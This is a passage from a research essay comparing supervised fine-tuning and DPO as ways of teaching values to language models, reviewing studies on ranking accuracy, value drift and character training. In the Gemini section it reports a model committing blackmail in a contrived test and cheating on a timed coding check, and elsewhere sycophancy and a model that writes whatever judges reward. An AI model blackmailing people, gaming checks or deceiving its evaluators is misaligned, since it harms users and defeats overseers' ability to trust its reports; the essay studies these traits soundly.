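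| DPO, kindness first | 83% | 2% | 15% |

On this prompt both developers would prefer the filtered model, which always gives the best answer. The ordering matters when the best answer isn't available. Suppose the writer asks for a yes or no, in one word, on whether the chapter is ready for a publisher. If the implicit rewards carry over to the new question, the honesty-first DPO model outputs "no" 88% of the time and the kindness-first one outputs "yes" 88% of the time. The filtered dataset contains nothing about this choice, so if the reference model gave each answer half the time, the filtered model probably still does.

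This is why researchers often test a model's values with dilemmas. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who noted that values become most apparent under challenge. Each of its test scenarios has two actions, each supported by a different value.

A developer could also compare every pair of answers once and keep all the winners. The honesty-first developer would then have two copies of the tactful criticism and one of the blunt criticism. The two developers' datasets would now differ, but SFT on the honesty-first dataset would train the model to be blunt a third of the time, because the dataset doesn't record that the blunt answer beat only a lie.

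Comparisons don't always reveal the ordering either. If every pair includes the tactful answer, that answer usually wins for both developers, and only the margins differ. The honesty-first judges prefer it to blunt criticism 73 times in 100 and to false praise 95 times in 100. The kindness-first judges prefer it to blunt criticism 95 times in 100 and to false praise 73 times in 100.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show how much such margins matter. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, then at the optimum of DPO or RLHF

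π(y_c | x) / π(y_r | x) = [π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a 51–49 split multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 1.5, and a 73–27 split multiplies them by about 21,000. But most preference datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice, so the two splits look the same in the data. A model can still learn the margins if it sees many similar pairs and in effect pools their labels.

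### Does DPO learn the ordering?

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Well-known models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, four models scored 40% to 42%, worse than guessing. With a typical β, they would have scored 93% to 99% at the exact optimum of their training objective.

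Researchers trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the pairs that a 2.8B Pythia model ranked incorrectly at the start, fewer than 10% had switched to the correct order when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point. The training loss fell mainly because the model widened the gap between responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

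The size of the initial error explains much of this. Let c be the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen one's under the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.47 if c is 5, to 0.13 if c is 20, and to 0.007 if c is 50. Differences of tens of units are normal between texts of different lengths.

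The paper also tested SFT on the chosen responses, which hardly raised ranking accuracy. It describes this result as unsurprising, because a model trained only on chosen responses gets no information about how they compare with rejected ones.

Ranking accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has learned an ordering, though. The chosen response is usually longer, which lowers its probability. Correcting for length raised the four models' scores from about 41% to about 54%. DPO also trains the change from the reference model, so a correct optimum can still rank the rejected response higher. In the sky question with β = 10, the best policy still gives the ocean answer 58% of the time, so a perfectly trained model would have a ranking accuracy of zero.

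Chen and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that users see samples from the model, not from its ratio to the reference model. But they don't recommend it as a measure of quality, and one of their results is consistent with that. As DPO moved the Pythia model far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the model's win rate fell.

DPO's implicit reward is a fairer test because it is what DPO trains. Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models by measuring how often each ranked a pair correctly. The table shows averages over six models, and guessing would score 50%.

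| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (math) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Math from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

DPO's score of 64.6% on held-out chat shows that it learns some of the ordering, but much less than a reward model learns from the same pairs. The fifth row is more worrying for anyone who wants to teach values, because the implicit reward ranked math solutions almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on math solutions from a different source. If training on honest answers likewise works only for answers worded like those in the dataset, the model hasn't learned much about honesty.

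Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for single-token responses, assuming that training changes only the vectors that turn the model's hidden embedding into logits. Suppose DPO trains a model to prefer "agree" to "disagree". The update changes only the vectors for those two tokens. The gap between the logits for "concur" and "object" therefore doesn't change, and the implicit reward can't rank them. An ordinary reward model can still rank "concur" and "object" if their embeddings resemble those of "agree" and "disagree".

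In the third row of the table, however, the implicit rewards did better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. So DPO's ordering isn't always tied to the wording of its training data.

### When a model's stances form

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how a model's answers to value-laden questions change during training. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. They checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

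They first ran SFT on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. SFT on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of this change happened in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca barely changed the same model's probability of a neutral answer (+0.01) but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

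The models were copying their training data. Of the WildChat conversations related to the 11 topics, 72% were neutral, and most of the neutral ones sampled were refusals to take a side. In Alpaca, 67% of the related examples were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach political opinions.

"Early" is relative here, because the model had already seen some 64,000 conversations by the 9% mark. That is also about the first point at which the researchers looked, since they saved a checkpoint about every 500 steps of a run of roughly 6,000.

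Next they applied DPO, SimPO and PPO to the SFT models, using the popular preference datasets UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report "minimal to no value drift". That describes DPO on UltraFeedback reasonably well, since no stance in their table changed by more than 0.13. It is less accurate for SimPO and PPO. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 shift on immigration that the researchers count as an effect of SFT.

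They think the shifts are small because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets rarely take different stances. Most pairs differ in style, such as tone or length. A model can learn to write more clearly from a pair of equally neutral answers about immigration, but not which position to take.

### Pairs that disagree about values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a 72B Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one condition they labeled the supporting answer as chosen, and in the other they labeled the opposing answer as chosen. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance rose for the 3B Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

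| Topic and chosen stance | DPO | SimPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | +0.53 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.46 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Abortion, support | +0.84 | +0.43 | −0.01 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.90 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Death penalty, support | +0.30 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.81 | −0.01 | +0.14 |

DPO can clearly change a model's stances when the training pairs contrast. Training on UltraFeedback changed support for immigration by only 0.02, although that dataset has more than six times as many pairs.

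The comparison between algorithms is much weaker, because DPO's learning rate was 0.00001, twenty times the rate for SimPO and PPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller shifts to its margin γ, saying that training nearly stops once a pair exceeds the margin. But changing γ barely affected the results, and the lower learning rate is a simpler explanation.

They attribute PPO's lack of movement to its KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger shifts. The starting point probably matters too. PPO learns only from answers the model writes, and after SFT on WildChat most of those were neutral, so there were few answers on either side to reward. When training started from an Alpaca model instead, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. (The appendix prints identical shifts for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one of these tables must be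 wrong.)

Their account of DPO has problems as well. They say that DPO amplifies stances the model already has and only partly shifts it toward unfamiliar ones, because the training signal is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a high probability. But every pair starts with the same weight, β/2, however likely its responses are. The abortion results don't fit this account either, because opposition rose by 0.90 in a model that had started out almost entirely neutral.

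In DPO's objective, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. They describe β this way for PPO, but write that in DPO a smaller β keeps the model closer and a larger β allows bigger shifts. They report that runs with different values of β confirmed their account of DPO. Short runs could give that result, because β also multiplies the size of DPO's early steps.

The experiment's most important gap is that it didn't include SFT on the chosen responses from the 9,453 pairs. SFT had already shifted the same model's stance a lot with data that nobody had designed to teach values, so SFT on thousands of openly supportive answers might well have shifted it again. The experiment shows that DPO can teach a stance when the pairs differ in stance, but not that the model needed the rejected answers to learn it.

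### Gemini after SFT alone

In Google DeepMind's 2026 Alignment Forum post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda ran SFT with Gemini's usual data on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. They then compared the resulting models with the finished products, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

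The tests covered several kinds of behavior:

- how often the model makes the wrong choice in a dilemma, and how often it notices that it is in a test
- how often it answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones that merely look harmful
- how often it cheats on a programming task in which a script measures its speed
- how it responds to 50,000 real user prompts

The SFT-only and finished models had very similar scores, which the researchers had not expected. They now see SFT as a promising stage at which to intervene, but they warn against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

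Similar scores before and after the later stages don't show that those stages *couldn't* change safety behavior. We would also expect similar scores if those stages' data and rewards had little to do with the behavior in these tests.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a second post from the same Google DeepMind team, examines three odd traits of Gemini: doubting that the year is really 2026, committing blackmail when a contrived test presents the opportunity, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different models. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it the date confusion and the blackmail, while Olmo's original answers did not. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the answers.

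They then tried to remove the date confusion and the blackmail by changing a small part of the Gemini data. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts on which either model's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

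Deleting bad examples leaves the model to generalize from the remaining data, which here came from a model with the same traits. Replacing them shows the model a different way to respond to the same prompts. Training on the replacements used only SFT with positive weights and no rejected responses. So filtering can fail to teach a value that imitating better answers would teach, and that failure alone isn't evidence that a model needs comparisons to learn it.

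The post also complicates the claim that safety behavior comes from SFT. It notes that once a teacher model has a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, SFT makes it easier to pass that behavior on to later models. A student can therefore learn a value by imitation even if preference training originally produced it in the teacher.

### Training character and safety with both methods

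A clean comparison would be to train one model by SFT on the chosen responses and another by DPO on the full pairs, then test both in new situations. Several recent studies come close to this design.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small models to take on 11 characters, such as loving, sarcastic or malicious. For each character they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model read the statements and produced the chosen responses by answering prompts in character. The rejected responses were the usual answers of the model in training to the same prompts. After DPO with a small SFT term, the model wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new character and was finally trained on them with SFT.

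To measure the effect, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and a judge guessed which trait the model had picked. The models came to pick desired traits more often and opposing traits less often, although the written statements described only the desired ones. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of the statements. Some of the decline is built into the measure, since picking one trait means passing over the other. That wouldn't explain why the natural opposites of the desired traits declined most, but the rejected responses might, because DPO used them to train the model away from its default manner.

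In another test, the trained model continued a conversation that began with an answer from the original model. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | After DPO | After DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

SFT made the character more robust, but it used text from a model that DPO had already trained. Maiya and colleagues didn't try SFT on the original chosen responses, so the results don't show whether contrasting them with rejected responses taught anything that imitating them would not have.

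In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) compare SFT and DPO on a new task. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and tried to make a model care less about one value at a time. The SFT version learned to give statements about that value the lowest rating on a six-point scale. The DPO version learned to prefer an opposing statement to the original. Both versions then judged personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The table shows how far the judgments moved in the direction expected of someone who cares less about the value.

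| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | −3.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5% | 0.3% |

SFT did much better than DPO, but the SFT model's task was to write numerical ratings and the DPO model's was to compare sentences. For the other nine values, SFT kept the ratings at the model's usual level, while DPO trained the model to prefer statements endorsing those values. Most of the DPO data therefore trained the model to endorse values, which may have outweighed the data meant to weaken one value.

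Other results suggest that DPO adds little after SFT. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), teams built SFT and DPO training data from explicit statements of norms. On one team's own 50 prompts, the SFT model and the model trained with both SFT and DPO each beat the untrained baseline 64% of the time and lost 2% of the time. Compared with each other, the two trained models tied 60% of the time. But DPO did help a second team's model on the other teams' prompts, where it won 40% of comparisons with the SFT-only model and lost 22%.

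*ArcANE* (2026) trains models to play fictional characters whose personalities change over a story. It describes DPO as sharpening what SFT had started. For example, the SFT model played Voldemort as stoic throughout, while the DPO model had him lose his composure at the right moment. DPO raised the score on 940 of 1,750 test questions and lowered it on 702.

The comparison with the most closely matched data is a small experiment in *Metis-SPECS* (2025), which ran SFT and DPO with the same chosen responses. SFT learned faster when the test required the same answer format as the training data, while DPO did better when the format was new. DPO with an SFT term generalized best. We would expect this pattern if comparisons teach something more general than imitation does, but the experiment tested generalization across answer formats rather than values.

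Liu and colleagues tested the widest range of values. For each of 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models, they trained four base models by DPO on 4,000 pairs and separately by SFT on filtered synthetic answers. On 11,188 test dilemmas, both methods consistently moved the models toward the intended value. The SFT and DPO data came from different sources, so the sizes of the shifts don't show which method is better.

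Liu and colleagues drew their DPO pairs from public datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, in which Bhatia and colleagues had found so little contrast. (The two papers share three authors.) Liu and colleagues selected only pairs in which one response clearly fit the value better, and they couldn't find enough pairs for 17 of their 66 original values. So standard datasets do contain pairs that can teach values, but those pairs are scattered among many others that differ mainly in style.

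### Imitation or missing contrast?

One of two possible readings of these results is that models get their values mainly from imitation, and preference training only refines them. The WildChat and Gemini experiments support this, as does the strong performance of SFT in Nie and colleagues' study. If this reading is right, developers who want an honest model should concentrate on who writes their SFT data.

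The other reading is that preference training can teach values, but the paired responses in the usual datasets differ little in the values they express. DPO's shift on immigration rose from 0.02 to 0.53 when the paired responses disagreed about immigration. The learning rate can't explain that difference, since Bhatia and colleagues list a single rate for all their DPO runs.

The second reading explains more of the evidence, because it predicts both the small shifts with ordinary pairs and the large ones with contrasting pairs. The first may still accurately describe how developers train most models today. The two readings are compatible, because SFT may set a model's values in practice if developers have not used data in the later stages that would change them.

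Neither reading settles whether the comparison itself matters, since a contrasting pair also contains a chosen response that a model could imitate. The best evidence comes from the sycophancy experiment by Blank and colleagues, in which DPO made a model much more likely to give in to users than SFT on the same chosen responses did. The comparisons clearly taught something that the chosen responses alone taught much less well, although the trait was undesirable.

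For values that developers do want, the missing experiment is to run SFT on the chosen answers from Bhatia and colleagues' pairs and DPO on the full pairs, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Researchers could then test both models on dilemmas like the one-word verdict on the novel, where the best kind of answer isn't possible. If the SFT model did as well there as the DPO model, contrast would matter only as a way to find good examples.

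### Stances and motives

All of these studies measure what models write or do. Bhatia and colleagues define values as hidden positions behind a model's answers, but they measure the stance of the answers. A model may support immigration in all 250 of its test answers on the topic because its training data did, without that support affecting how it screens job applications.

Nie and colleagues found a gap between what their SFT models said about a value and how the models judged real conflicts. The models learned to give statements about conformity low ratings, but the judgments of all three moved slightly in the wrong direction.

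Maiya and colleagues tried to look past surface behavior by telling their models to stop role-playing and answer naturally. The trained characters mostly persisted, while characters created by a system prompt often disappeared. This shows that the new manner had become the model's default, but not why the model behaves that way. A loving manner could come from something like concern for the user or from a learned habit of sounding kind.

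Comparisons offer only limited help with this problem. The honesty-first developer's verdicts on the novel are equally consistent with a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to write whatever the judges will reward. The two aims lead to different answers only when a false answer would fool the judges. The judges then choose the false answer, so the pair enters the dataset with the wrong label.
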